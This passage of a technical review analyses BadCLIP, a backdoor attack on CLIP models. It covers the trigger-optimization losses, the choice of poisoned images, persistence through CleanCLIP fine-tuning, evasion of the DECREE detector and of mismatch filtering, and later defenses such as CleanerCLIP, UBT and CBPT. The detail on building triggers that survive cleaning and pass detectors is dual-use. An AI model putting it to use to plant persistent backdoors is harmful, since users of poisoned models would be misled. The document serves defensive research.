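Here $P(\Theta)$ is the result of pretraining, and the other two factors measure how well the weights fit the clean and the poisoned data. The defender wants to return close to $P(\Theta)$, so the clean data has to cancel the influence of the poisoned data. Liang and colleagues draw two principles for the attacker from this.

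The first is to change the weights as little as possible, which leaves less for a detector to find or a defender to undo.

The second is to make the poisoned examples agree with the clean data, because fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the clean pairs teach the model something that conflicts with it. The attacker doesn't have the defender's data, but a defender who wants to keep the model accurate will probably choose pairs similar to those used in pretraining, so the attacker can use ordinary web photos and captions of bananas instead.

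### What the trigger is optimized for

The trigger is a 16 × 16 patch in the center of the image, about 0.5% of its area. The attacker freezes the clean model and adjusts the patch's pixels until images that carry it have the desired embeddings, which are defined by two terms in the optimization objective.

The text term brings triggered images close to captions about bananas:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle \hat{u}_i, v_i^{*}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \hat{u}_i, v_k\rangle/\tau)}
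$$

Here $\hat{u}_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ with the patch, $v_i^{*}$ is the embedding of a caption about bananas, and $v_k$ are the captions in the batch. This is the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, but the patch is optimized while the weights are held fixed. The term is small when the clean model already matches triggered images with banana captions. Poisoned pairs built with such a patch leave the model little to learn, so training on them should change the weights only slightly. Ideally for the attacker, the patch would work on the clean model without any poisoning.

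The image term brings triggered images close to photos of real bananas:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(\hat{u}_i, u^{*}) - d(\hat{u}_i, u_i) + m\bigr)
$$

Here, $d$ is a distance between embeddings, $u^{*}$ is the embedding of a real banana photo, $u_i$ is the embedding of the image without the patch, and $m$ is a margin. For a dog photo, the term reaches zero once the patched photo's embedding is closer to the banana photo's embedding than to the original dog photo's embedding by at least $m$. By contrast, a BadNet patch is random noise, and the attacker does nothing to make it resemble bananas.

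The attacker then adds the finished patch to 1,500 images and gives them real captions about bananas from the dataset, such as "cheerful baby is eating a banana". A third are images without bananas that the clean model already rates as banana-like, a third are the images it rates as least banana-like, and the rest are random. Liang and colleagues expected this mix to teach the backdoor better than random images alone.

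Singh and colleagues describe BadCLIP as also trying to keep the weights close to their original values during poisoning. The algorithm in the supplementary material of *BadCLIP* has no separate loss term for this. It trains the model on the poisoned dataset with the ordinary contrastive loss, and only the design of the trigger keeps the change small. Singh and colleagues also used ordinary contrastive training for their ViT-B/32 version, so it is closer to the original attack than it may seem.

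### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and a length of one, so an angle describes each one. Photos of real bananas lie at 0° and photos of dogs at 90°. Poisoning has left the banana caption at 50° and the dog caption at 110°. The model assigns an image to the caption closest to it in angle, which is the one with the higher cosine similarity.

One trigger moves images to an angle of 75° from real bananas, a cosine similarity of 0.26. A second trigger moves them much closer, to 15°. Both triggers work before cleaning.

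The defender now fine-tunes on clean pairs. The caption-to-image half of the contrastive loss pulls the banana caption towards photos of real bananas and pushes it away from photos of dogs. Suppose this moves the caption from 50° to 30° and everything else stays in place.

| Image | Angle | Similarity to dog caption | Similarity to banana caption before cleaning | Similarity to banana caption after cleaning | Predicted class before and after |
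|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real banana | 0° | −0.34 | 0.64 | 0.87 | banana, banana |
| Dog | 90° | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.50 | dog, dog |
| Dog with far trigger | 75° | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.71 | banana, dog |
| Dog with close trigger | 15° | −0.09 | 0.82 | 0.97 | banana, banana |

For the far trigger, similarity to the banana caption falls from 0.91 to 0.71, below the 0.82 for the dog caption, so the backdoor stops working. For the close trigger, the same clean pairs raise the similarity from 0.82 to 0.97. The example also illustrates the first principle, because poisoned pairs with the close trigger would hardly have pulled the banana caption away from real bananas, leaving the defender little to correct.

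The example moves only one caption, whereas real fine-tuning changes both encoders. The example also assumes that the clean data contains banana pairs, but it may contain very few. Liang and colleagues used 1,900 banana pairs from CC3M to optimize the trigger. If those were most of the banana pairs among its 3 million, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about 60. With so few, the backdoor may survive less because the clean pairs reinforce it than because nothing in them pushes the model to stop using the features that the patch exploits. Fine-tuning one model on clean data with banana pairs and another on clean data without them would show which reason matters more, but Liang and colleagues report no such test.

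### The main test

Liang and colleagues used the common setup and then cleaned each model on a subset of CC3M, either by plain fine-tuning or with CleanCLIP. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about four or five points, whether or not the model had a backdoor. The table lists the ASR for each trigger, starting with the one that best survived CleanCLIP.

| Trigger | No defense | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP |
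|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
| SIG | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| Blended | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| BadNet | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| SSBA | 50.28% | 3.80% | 4.13% |

BadCLIP is barely stronger than TrojVQA or Blended before a defense is applied. After CleanCLIP, however, it still succeeds on 89.60% of triggered images, compared with 44.30% for TrojVQA and 17.13% for BadNet.

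The self-supervised loss also adds almost no protection against BadCLIP. CleanCLIP lowers BadNet's ASR 47 points further than plain fine-tuning does, but BadCLIP's only three points further. This fits BadCLIP's design, because its patch exploits features that the model had already learned in pretraining and needs for recognizing real bananas, and both of CleanCLIP's losses tend to preserve such features. The BadNet patch instead depends on a link that the model learned from poisoned pairs, which is easy to lose when the weights change.

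Part of BadCLIP's effect may not come from a backdoor at all. Its first stage produces something very similar to an adversarial patch, a pattern optimized to fool an unaltered model without any poisoning. If the patch already fools the clean model on some images, fine-tuning on clean data has no learned link to remove in those cases.

Liang and colleagues don't report how often the patch succeeds on the clean model. They report that ASR rises significantly as the number of poisoned pairs increases from 75 to 1,500, so the patch alone can't account for the full 98.81%. Without the clean-model figure, it's impossible to tell how much of that success poisoning added.

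### What each part of the attack contributes

The next table shows the results when the attacker uses only part of the method. TrojVQA is the baseline because it also optimizes a patch, though towards a single sentence, and adds a trigger word to the caption.

| Version | ASR, no defense | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVQA | 98.21% | 44.30% |
| Text term only | 98.52% | 74.47% |
| Image term only | 97.17% | 65.24% |
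| Both terms | 98.62% | 87.56% |
| Both terms and selected images | 98.81% | 89.60% |

Each term helps on its own, and the two together do better than either. An attack with only the text term survives CleanCLIP better than one with only the image term, even though Liang and colleagues introduced the image term to resist fine-tuning and the text term mainly to keep the change in the weights small. Evidently, a trigger that needs little change to the weights is also hard to remove.

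In the supplement's tests of the text term, optimizing the patch on stock phrases about bananas, like those used in zero-shot classification, gave an ASR of 60.96% after CleanCLIP. Real captions about bananas raised it to 72.53%, and altering some of the captions and photos during optimization raised it to 74.47%. So most of the gain over TrojVQA comes from using many varied captions. A patch that fits many captions has to match what they have in common, while one tuned to a single sentence may depend on details of that sentence's embedding, which fine-tuning can easily shift.

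For the image term, pulling triggered images towards real bananas gave 58.18%, and also pushing them away from their originals gave 65.24%.

The choice of images to poison matters mainly when it goes wrong. With a simpler version of the trigger, optimized only on real captions, the supplement gives these results after CleanCLIP:

| Images poisoned | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|
| Random | 72.53% |
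| Only those most like bananas | 24.54% |
| Only those least like bananas | 59.58% |
| A third of each | 78.44% |

Images that already resemble bananas make poor poison on their own. The model can match them with banana captions partly by their content, so the match depends less on the patch. The least banana-like images also do worse than random ones. The reason is less clear, but they may be too similar to each other for the backdoor to carry over to other photos. In the full attack, the mix raised ASR by only two points, from 87.56% to 89.60%. Liang and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so a difference this small could be chance.

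### Other clean data and other test images

The second principle assumes that the defender's data resembles the attacker's. This held in the main test, where both used data from CC3M. Liang and colleagues therefore also ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions and 85,000 from COCO. The first column of figures gives the CA of the BadCLIP model after cleaning, and the others give ASR.

| Clean data | CA, BadCLIP model | BadNet | TrojVQA | BadCLIP |
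|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 53.98% | 17.13% | 44.30% | 89.60% |
| SBU Captions | 49.52% | 10.51% | 49.01% | 87.21% |
| COCO | 49.17% | 21.83% | 41.39% | 79.96% |

Changing the source of the clean data lowers the model's accuracy by four or five points and barely weakens BadCLIP, so the attacker doesn't need to guess the defender's dataset exactly. This is only a mild test of the principle, because photos of bananas probably look much the same to CLIP in all three collections.

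The COCO result is some evidence against the idea that real bananas in the clean data reinforce the trigger. Banana is one of COCO's 80 labeled object categories, so COCO should contain far more bananas than a random sample of CC3M, yet BadCLIP's ASR is lowest after fine-tuning on COCO. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the COCO run also used a different number of pairs and, judging by the loss of accuracy, changed the model more.

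The supplement also reports tests on four variants of ImageNet, including one made of sketches and one of artworks, cartoons and similar images. After CleanCLIP on CC3M, BadCLIP's ASR ranged from 90.18% to 96.83%. It was highest on ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that models often misclassify. BadNet's and TrojVQA's ASRs were also highest there, at 39.04% and 71.51%. CA on that dataset was only about 8%, and a trigger can presumably change a prediction more easily when the model has low confidence in it.

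### Linear probes

The clearest evidence for the image term comes from a test without captions. Liang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each image encoder, and BadCLIP's ASR was 99.14%, while every other trigger's was below 0.2%.

This is expected, because the probe learns which region of the embedding space contains photos of bananas, and BadCLIP moves triggered images into that region. In this setup, the other triggers move images close to the word "banana" but not into that region. A user who downloads the poisoned model and trains a classifier on clean labeled images would therefore inherit BadCLIP's backdoor but not the others.

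CleanCLIP was more effective against BadCLIP here than in zero-shot classification, but the probe still classified about two thirds of triggered images as bananas (66.40% ASR, with a probe accuracy of 63.15%). CleanCLIP therefore seems to have moved triggered images away from real banana images more than from banana captions.

### Detecting the model or the poisoned pairs

DECREE checks an image encoder for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It searches for a pattern that acts like a trigger and measures how large that pattern has to be. A small pattern should be enough in a backdoored encoder, so DECREE flags a model when the pattern's size is less than 10% of the maximum.

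DECREE gave OpenAI's clean encoder a score of 0.167. Four older attacks scored between 0.017 and 0.054, so DECREE flagged all of them, but BadCLIP scored 0.136 and passed. BadCLIP's real patch covers 0.5% of the image, so a perfect reconstruction would have scored about 0.005. DECREE's search evidently didn't find the patch, and it produced a pattern spread over the whole image, as it did for the clean encoder.

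The DECREE score depends on how the attacker optimizes the patch. Based on the raw sizes in the supplement, a patch optimized with stock phrases would score about 0.046, and one optimized with real captions about 0.095, just low enough for DECREE to flag it. Adding altered captions and photos raised the score to about 0.194, higher than the clean encoder's. Liang and colleagues take a high score as a sign that poisoning changed the weights little. This evidence is indirect, because DECREE doesn't compare the weights before and after poisoning, and they report no measurement that does.

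They also considered a defender who has the poisoned dataset and uses OpenAI's clean model to look for mismatched pairs, much as Bansal and colleagues did with Anti-Backdoor Learning. After the defender removed the 2,000 most suspicious pairs and trained on the rest, ASR was 70.01% for BadNet, 25.42% for SSBA and 89.03% for BadCLIP. BadCLIP's pairs are hard to find this way because the attacker optimized the patch to match banana captions in the same model that scores the pairs. A filter based on a different model might find more of them, but Liang and colleagues didn't try one.

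All three attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the version of this defense that also makes the model unlearn the suspicious pairs. These figures are hard to interpret because one of the attacks, SSBA, succeeds only 50.28% of the time without a defense.

### What the derivation proves

The Bayesian argument explains how Liang and colleagues arrived at the design, but it doesn't show that a backdoor built this way must survive. In exact Bayesian learning, the factor for the poisoned data stays in the formula regardless of what the trigger looks like or how much clean data comes later, so by that logic BadNet should persist too. But neural networks forget when they train on new data, and how much they forget depends on the direction in which the new data pushes the weights.

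The supplement therefore adds a theorem about gradients. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ be the gradients of the contrastive loss on the clean data and on the poisoned pairs, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. After one small step of clean fine-tuning, the loss on the poisoned pairs is approximately

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}^{\text{after}} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}^{\text{before}} - \eta\,\langle g_{\text{poison}}, g_{\text{clean}}\rangle .
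$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, the clean step doesn't raise the loss on the poisoned pairs, so the model doesn't forget them. This is true of any two datasets whose gradients don't oppose each other. Liang and colleagues needed to prove that BadCLIP's poisoned pairs have this property, but they assume it, reasoning that the poisoned pairs have nearly the same distribution as real banana pairs. However, the pixels of a dog photo with a small patch are nothing like those of a banana photo. Only the embeddings are similar, and only in the model the attacker used for the optimization.

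The same passage assumes that the clean dataset doesn't contain the target class. This fits poorly with the second principle, in which poisoned images survive because they resemble the real bananas in the clean data.

The experiments suggest that the assumption holds only in part. If clean steps never raised the loss on triggered images, ASR should stay about the same after fine-tuning, but it fell from 98.81% to 89.60% in the original test and much further in a later one. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang and colleagues call their new analysis the first theoretical proof that such an attack persists, which implies that the earlier theorem did not prove it.

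### How the defenses were set up

BadCLIP designs its trigger to survive fine-tuning in general but does not optimize it against CleanCLIP, which would require running the defense, or an approximation of it, while adjusting the patch. Its optimization uses only the frozen clean model. It borrows the two methods that CleanCLIP uses to alter images and captions, but it alters each photo before adding the patch, so the patch stays intact. The attack's resistance therefore comes from where the trigger lies in the clean model's embedding space. The attacker needs that model or a good substitute, and anyone can download OpenAI's CLIP.

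Liang and colleagues note that an attacker who can only poison the training data could also use their method, because it uses CLIP's ordinary training loss. The experiments support this only for a victim who fine-tunes the same public model that the attacker used. They did not test whether the trigger works on a model trained from scratch, where the attacker has no finished model to optimize the trigger against.

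Liang and colleagues did not tune CleanCLIP to remove BadCLIP. According to the supplement, they used the same settings against every attack and chose the learning rate, 0.0000045, to keep a suitable clean accuracy. Bansal and colleagues had used a rate of only 0.000001 on the same pretrained model, so this wasn't an unusually weak version of the defense. But the amount of clean data is uncertain, because the main paper gives 100,000 pairs and the supplement gives 10,000. Bansal and colleagues used 250,000.

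These choices had a large effect. Singh and colleagues reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 40.1% using CleanCLIP with a learning rate more than four times as high. They had tuned that rate on their striped patch, so the improvement didn't require knowledge of BadCLIP's trigger. The striped patch kept an ASR of 62.3%, though at a somewhat higher poisoning rate, so a simple pattern can be harder to remove than an optimized one.

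BadCLIP remained more effective in image search, where a caption naming the target was among the five best matches for 62.6% of triggered COCO images after the same cleaning. Researchers have since built defenses specifically against BadCLIP.

Neither the main paper nor the supplement reports a test of full supervised fine-tuning, the most effective defense in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The linear probe is no substitute, because it leaves the encoder unchanged and so can't remove the backdoor from it. It is hard to predict whether BadCLIP would survive full supervised fine-tuning. This defense changes the encoder far more than CleanCLIP does, which should help the defender, but labeled ImageNet data includes photos of bananas, and training on them could preserve the features that the trigger imitates.

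## Later defenses aimed at BadCLIP

Fine-tuning on clean photos and captions of bananas does little to weaken BadCLIP's trigger, because the model already represents the patch as similar to a banana. Later defenses therefore do more than ordinary clean fine-tuning. CleanerCLIP adds captions with deliberately wrong details. UBT (Unlearn Backdoor Threats) searches the training data for poisoned pairs and trains the model to unlearn them. CBPT (class-wise backdoor prompt tuning) and InverTune approximate the trigger and train the model to resist it.

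The table shows how BadCLIP performs against three of these defenses on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model. *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) report tests of their own methods. The figures for UBT and a second set for CleanerCLIP come from the comparison in *BadCLIP++* (Liang and colleagues, 2026). CA and ASR are percentages before and after the defense.

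| Defense | Tested by | What changes | What the defender needs | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanerCLIP | Xun and colleagues | Both encoders | 500,000 clean pairs | 58.77 → 51.29 | 99.27 → 17.85 |
| CleanerCLIP | Liang and colleagues | Both encoders | Clean pairs | 58.60 → 52.95 | 98.81 → 1.61 |
| UBT | Liang and colleagues | The model's weights | The poisoned dataset and a clean CLIP | 58.60 → 53.38 | 98.81 → 0.02 |
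| CBPT | Kong and colleagues | Text prompts only | 16,000 labeled images | 58.72 → 59.18 | 98.81 → 0.54 |

BadCLIP is older than all three defenses, so these figures don't show how well the defenses would work against an attacker who expected them. The later BadCLIP++ attack survives both CleanerCLIP and UBT.

### How CleanerCLIP rewrites captions

CleanerCLIP keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third, which uses two new versions of a caption. A parser finds the caption's subject, its object, the verb that connects them and any adjectives. One version, the positive text, keeps only these words. The other, the negative text, which Xun and colleagues call counterfactual, has the same structure but replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, chosen at random. The replacements come from lists of 3,000 words, compiled with ChatGPT and the dictionary database WordNet.

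For example, the caption "a brown dog is chasing a red ball in the park" might give the positive text "brown dog chasing red ball" and the negative text "brown dog painting red ball" or "brown kettle chasing red violin". If the caption is very short, such as "a picture of an apple", the positive text is just "apple".

In each epoch, CleanerCLIP does this for $K$ randomly chosen pairs. The image-to-text half of the new loss is

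$$
-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_i, p_i\rangle/t_p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\langle u_i, p_j\rangle/t_p)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\langle u_i, n_k\rangle/t_n)} ,
$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of the image, $p_i$ the embedding of its positive text and $n_k$ that of a negative text. (The printed formula has $n_i$ in the last sum, which looks like a slip.) The temperatures $t_p$ and $t_n$ are both 0.3. The other half of the loss starts from the positive text and looks for its image.

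The loss is small when an image is closer to its own positive text than to the negative texts or the other images' positive texts. In ordinary contrastive training, most of the wrong captions in a batch describe something else, so a rough match is enough to pick out the right one. A negative text can differ from the right one by a single word, so the model has to use that word to tell them apart.

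Xun and colleagues argue that this breaks BadCLIP because random replacements change what a caption means, while CleanCLIP's edits barely do. The attacker optimized the patch to match the clean model's embeddings of banana captions. The text encoder has to rearrange its embeddings to separate sentences that differ by one word, and this may well move the banana captions away from those positions. The image encoder also has to match more of the picture to the caption, and a patched photo of a dog still shows a dog. The defender doesn't need to know the target. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how far the banana captions move.

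Better evidence that the new, third loss reduces ASR comes from a comparison using the same data, learning rate and number of epochs. CleanCLIP left BadCLIP at an ASR of 69.87%. Adding the third loss reduced it to 17.85% and lowered CA by a further 1.3 points. "Banana" was then among the model's top ten guesses for 28.08% of triggered images, compared with 91.96% after CleanCLIP.

The defense needs few altered captions. Out of 500,000 pairs, Xun and colleagues used 1,000 altered captions per epoch against older triggers and 3,000 against BadCLIP. A real defender wouldn't know which number to choose but could always use 3,000, because going from 50 to 3,000 lowered clean accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.29%.

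The total loss of accuracy is larger, at 7.5 points, and most of it comes from the fine-tuning that CleanerCLIP shares with CleanCLIP. PAR left a higher ASR of 30.4% but kept CA at 53.4%. The test also gave the defender an advantage that few real defenders would have, because attacker and defender used the same 500,000 pairs from CC3M, the defender presumably with the clean versions.

Xun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers in text. Linear probes on a BadNet model cleaned with their defense were about as accurate as probes on one cleaned with CleanCLIP. Probing a cleaned BadCLIP model would be a harder test, because that backdoor also works without captions, but the main paper does not report an attack success rate for it.

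### Two sets of results for CleanerCLIP

The 2026 comparison supports the claim that CleanerCLIP is much better than CleanCLIP against BadCLIP, but not the claim that it is better against every trigger. The table gives ASR after each defense.

| Trigger | CleanCLIP, Xun and colleagues | CleanerCLIP, Xun and colleagues | CleanCLIP, Liang and colleagues | CleanerCLIP, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
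| BadNet | 1.88% | 0.45% | 17.13% | 38.77% |
| Blended | 13.29% | 12.84% | 18.43% | 14.05% |
| WaNet | 0.53% | 0.15% | 14.24% | 2.05% |
| SIG | 10.06% | 1.41% | 30.89% | 15.02% |
| SSBA | 3.87% | 1.06% | 4.10% | 0.12% |
| TrojVQA | – | – | 44.30% | 9.16% |
| BadCLIP | 69.87% | 17.85% | 89.60% | 1.61% |

The BadNet result is odd because CleanerCLIP includes everything in CleanCLIP, yet in the later comparison it leaves more than twice as much of the backdoor as CleanCLIP does. Gentler training may be one reason. The cleaned BadNet model had a CA of 54.22%, compared with 52.64% in the original test, so it had probably changed less. Several of the CleanCLIP figures are also identical to those in the 2024 BadCLIP paper. If Liang and colleagues reused them, the two defenses may have run under different conditions.

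The later table seems to have shifted the figures in its SIG row by one column. In 2024, Liang and colleagues reported 30.89% for plain fine-tuning and 21.72% for CleanCLIP. With the figures corrected, CleanerCLIP still does better than CleanCLIP, but by about seven points instead of sixteen.

CleanerCLIP did worse than CleanCLIP against two attacks that alter the image encoder directly, BadEncoder (32.69% against 15.23%) and INACTIVE (36.98% against 16.29%). A BadNet patch has no meaning that a caption could contradict, and the same may be true of these attacks' triggers. That would explain why changing captions helps little against them, but not why CleanerCLIP did worse than CleanCLIP alone. The new loss may have interfered with the old ones, or the settings may have differed.

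The disagreement about BadNet matters more to a defender than the one about BadCLIP. Both groups found a large improvement against BadCLIP's optimized trigger, whether the remaining ASR is 2% or 18%. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't assume that a defense suited to BadCLIP, the harder attack, also works against BadNet's plain noise patch.

### Unlearning a sample of the poison

UBT needs the poisoned dataset. *Efficient Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Liang et al., 2024) describes the defender as a platform where customers train models, which may inspect both the data and the trained model. An earlier version, *Unlearning Backdoor Threats* (Liang, Liu et al., 2024), had the same basic design. Siyuan Liang, the lead author of BadCLIP, worked on both versions and on CleanerCLIP.

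The search for poisoned pairs begins like the one Bansal and colleagues tried, using a clean CLIP model to find the pairs whose image and caption match worst. The worst-matching pairs, roughly 1% of the dataset, become the suspect set. In the common setup this would be 5,000 pairs, more than three times the number the attacker poisoned, so the set also includes many clean pairs with poor captions.

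To tell them apart, UBT makes the backdoor stronger. It trains the poisoned model further on

$$
\frac{1}{|D_{\text{susp}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{susp}}}\bigl(\langle u_i, v_i\rangle - 1\bigr)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{normal}}) ,
$$

where $D_{\text{susp}}$ is the suspect set and $D_{\text{normal}}$ is the rest of the data. The first term pushes the similarity within each suspect pair towards 1. The poisoned pairs share a trigger, so the model can fit all of them at once by relying on it more. A clean pair with a bad caption has nothing comparable to offer, and the second term discourages the model from fitting such pairs by memorizing them. UBT then examines the suspect pairs again with this overfitted model and selects a small subset that best represents the backdoor.

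In the last step, UBT makes the original poisoned model forget only part of each of these pairs. It works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that the text encoder reads. It tries to break the link between the image and the compromised part of the pair while keeping what the model correctly learned from the rest.

Liu and colleagues report that, in their own tests, their defense had a 19% lower ASR and a 2.57% higher CA than the best earlier defense. In the 2026 comparison, UBT reduced the ASR of BadCLIP to 0.02%, that of BadNet, Blended, WaNet, SIG and TrojVQA to 0.27% or less, and that of SSBA to 4.33%.

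The result for BadCLIP is surprising because removing suspicious pairs with the help of OpenAI's clean model, which UBT also suggests for its first search, had left an ASR of 89.03%. Removal probably does worse because it has to catch nearly every poisoned pair, whereas unlearning needs only enough of them to show the model what to forget. A larger suspect set also helps. But unlearning doesn't always work. Anti-Backdoor Learning also unlearns suspect pairs, and it left BadCLIP with an ASR of 99.68% in the same comparison.

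UBT lowered CA by 1.5 to 8.4 points on models with these seven triggers, and by 5.2 points on the BadCLIP model. On a model without a backdoor, it lowered CA by only 0.6 points. The size of the drop did not match how hard the backdoor was to remove. CA fell by 2.4 points for Blended and 8.3 for WaNet, although UBT removed both backdoors almost completely.

This casts doubt on how Liu and colleagues propose to tune the method. Because a defender can measure CA but not ASR, they assume that the two fall together and accept some loss of accuracy to remove the backdoor. The figures for Blended and WaNet suggest that a drop in CA is a poor indicator of how much of the backdoor is left. The comparison between PAR and CleanCLIP also suggests this, since they left very different ASRs at nearly equal accuracy.

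UBT requires the training data, so it can't help someone who downloads only a finished model. It suits a company that trains on web data, keeps that data and later suspects a problem. Even then, it depends on some poisoned pairs looking mismatched to the clean model.

### Rebuilding the trigger and changing the prompts

CBPT leaves both encoders unchanged and changes the text that represents each class. It replaces the words "a photo of a" in each class caption with four learned vectors, a different set for every class, and keeps the class name at the end. The learned text still goes through the poisoned text encoder, but its embedding can differ from that of the original caption. Kong and colleagues want to move the embedding so that images of real bananas still match it and triggered images no longer do.

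The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CBPT builds a substitute for each training image. It first guesses a target, namely the wrong class that the model rates as most similar to the image. It then picks a real photo of that class and looks for a small amount of noise $\delta$ that makes

$$
\langle f(x+\delta), f(x)\rangle - \langle f(x+\delta), f(x_{\text{pos}})\rangle
$$

as small as possible. Here $f$ is the image encoder, $x$ is the original image and $x_{\text{pos}}$ is the photo of the guessed class. The noise moves the image away from its original embedding and towards the other class, which is what BadCLIP's image term does with a patch.

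CBPT then trains the prompts on the clean and noisy images together. One loss rewards predicting the correct class for both. Another lowers the model's confidence in the guessed class for the noisy image, and a third keeps the predictions for the two versions of an image similar. CBPT alternates between finding new noise and updating the prompts. Training lasts 20 epochs, and the first five use only the first loss.

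Kong and colleagues say they limit the noise's total size ($\ell_2$ norm) to 6/255. Taken literally, that allows a total change no larger than shifting one color value of one pixel by six steps out of 255, which could hardly move an embedding. The real limit was probably looser, so the published description may not be enough to repeat the experiment.

Using 16 labeled ImageNet images per class, CBPT lowered the average ASR across seven attacks from 85.17% to 0.39%, while average CA stayed at about 58.9%. Kong and colleagues report that one image per class was enough to remove BadCLIP. In their tests, CleanCLIP left BadCLIP's ASR at 94.44%, but this was a mild run that lowered CA by only one point. Singh and colleagues had brought that ASR down to 40.1% by accepting a larger drop in CA.

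CBPT also trades accuracy for security, even though its accuracy stays stable. It trains its prompts on labeled images of the same 1,000 classes that the test uses, which should raise accuracy. With one learned vector per class instead of four, CA on the BadCLIP model was 60.15% and ASR was 3.42%. With 16 vectors, CA was 55.78% and ASR was 0.44%. Part of the accuracy that the defender gives up is therefore a gain that the training would otherwise have brought.

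The substitute may not matter much for the older triggers, because fitting a text embedding to each class with labeled images is close to training a linear probe, which already stops every trigger except BadCLIP's in the common setup. Refitting the classes can't be enough against BadCLIP. The table gives the ASR from Kong and colleagues' tests with different choices of $x_{\text{pos}}$, which support this reading.

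| Photo of the guessed class | BadNet | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one closest to the original image | 0.26% | 8.27% | 24.71% |
| A random one | 0.16% | 2.06% | 7.61% |
| The one farthest from the original image | 0.08% | 0.35% | 0.54% |

CBPT removes the BadNet backdoor whichever photo it uses. Against BadCLIP, a distant photo produces noise that moves the image further into the other class, and the attack success rate (ASR) is far lower than with a closer photo.

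CBPT's main drawback is that the model itself is still poisoned. The repair consists of 1,000 learned class prompts, which protect only users who classify images into those classes with those prompts. A user who searches images with ordinary sentences, adds a new class or trains a probe on the image encoder is still exposed to the backdoor. Kong and colleagues tested the prompts on other kinds of images, and the ASR rose by only 0.12 points on ImageNet-V2, but these tests used the same classes.

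*InverTune* (2025) goes further and changes the model. It identifies a target label using adversarial perturbations, reconstructs a trigger for that label using gradients, and then fine-tunes the model, taking its internal activations into account. If this works, the repaired model should also be safe for uses that CBPT's prompts don't cover.

### What happens when the reconstruction is wrong

A defense that trains against a reconstructed trigger teaches the model to resist that pattern. If the real trigger works differently, the backdoor can survive, and a defender who can measure only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect it. For example, the weakest version of CBPT left BadCLIP with an attack success rate of 24.71%, but its clean accuracy was 58.65%, only half a point below that of the best version.

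*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a search goes wrong. Many methods assume that the trigger covers only a few pixels, so when it is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, they push a few pixels to extreme values and miss it. Other searches find universal adversarial noise, a pattern that fools the model on most images although nobody planted it. Because the search then seems to have succeeded, the defender may reject a clean model or repair the wrong weakness.

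Jindal and colleagues studied the other attack called BadCLIP, by Bai and colleagues, along with three older triggers adapted to the same kind of model. They measured how well each defense separated backdoored from clean models using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two established methods that reconstruct the trigger scored 0.495 and 0.687. Jindal and colleagues' own method scored 0.973 and classified 47 of 50 models correctly. When they fine-tuned models on images with the reconstructed trigger and the correct labels, ASR fell below 10% and accuracy changed by at most about one point. A good reconstruction can therefore make it possible to repair a model with little compute, but the older methods' low scores show that reconstruction can easily fail.

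*InverTune* begins by identifying the target label, so a mistake there would direct its later steps at the wrong class. CBPT avoids relying on a single decision by guessing a class for each image separately. However, most of these guesses probably have nothing to do with the attacker's target, since the class most easily confused with a photo of one dog breed is usually another breed.

BadCLIP's patch is hard to reconstruct visually. DECREE, the detection tool from the previous section, had a success rate of only 30% against it in the 2026 comparison. But a substitute can look different from the patch as long as it moves images into the same part of the embedding space. BadCLIP's patch is designed to move images close to those of real bananas, so noise that moves an image towards photos of another class is a reasonable imitation.

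The repair is possible because BadCLIP leaves a gap between the embeddings of triggered images and those of real bananas. Kong and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that the triggered images lay on the banana side of the boundary but apart from the real bananas. Such plots can distort distances, but the low ASR and unchanged CA after CBPT also suggest that the two groups can be separated. If an attacker closed the gap completely, no text embedding could accept real bananas and reject triggered images, so a defender would have to change the image encoder.

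### Choosing clean data by the suspected label

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* introduces EftCLIP, which tries to identify the backdoor's target label rather than the trigger's exact appearance. The poisoned CLIP model produces a ranked list of objects in an image, and a separate segmentation model checks for them. If CLIP ranks "umbrella" first but the segmentation model finds no umbrella, the defender flags that label as suspect. The defender then fine-tunes CLIP with CleanCLIP's settings on a clean dataset that includes extra image-text pairs for the suspect labels.

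With 250,000 clean pairs, EftCLIP lowered ASR on OpenAI's model from 94.60% to 13.87%, while CA fell 0.2 points to 58.20%. The CleanCLIP baseline figures (17% ASR and 57% CA) are identical to those of Bansal and colleagues, whose target was "banana" rather than "umbrella", so the baseline and EftCLIP results may not come from the same poisoned model. On models trained from scratch, EftCLIP with 100,000 pairs left ASR at 9.70% for BadNet and 12.30% for WaNet. The WaNet result is worse than the 0.1% Bansal and colleagues reported for CleanCLIP.

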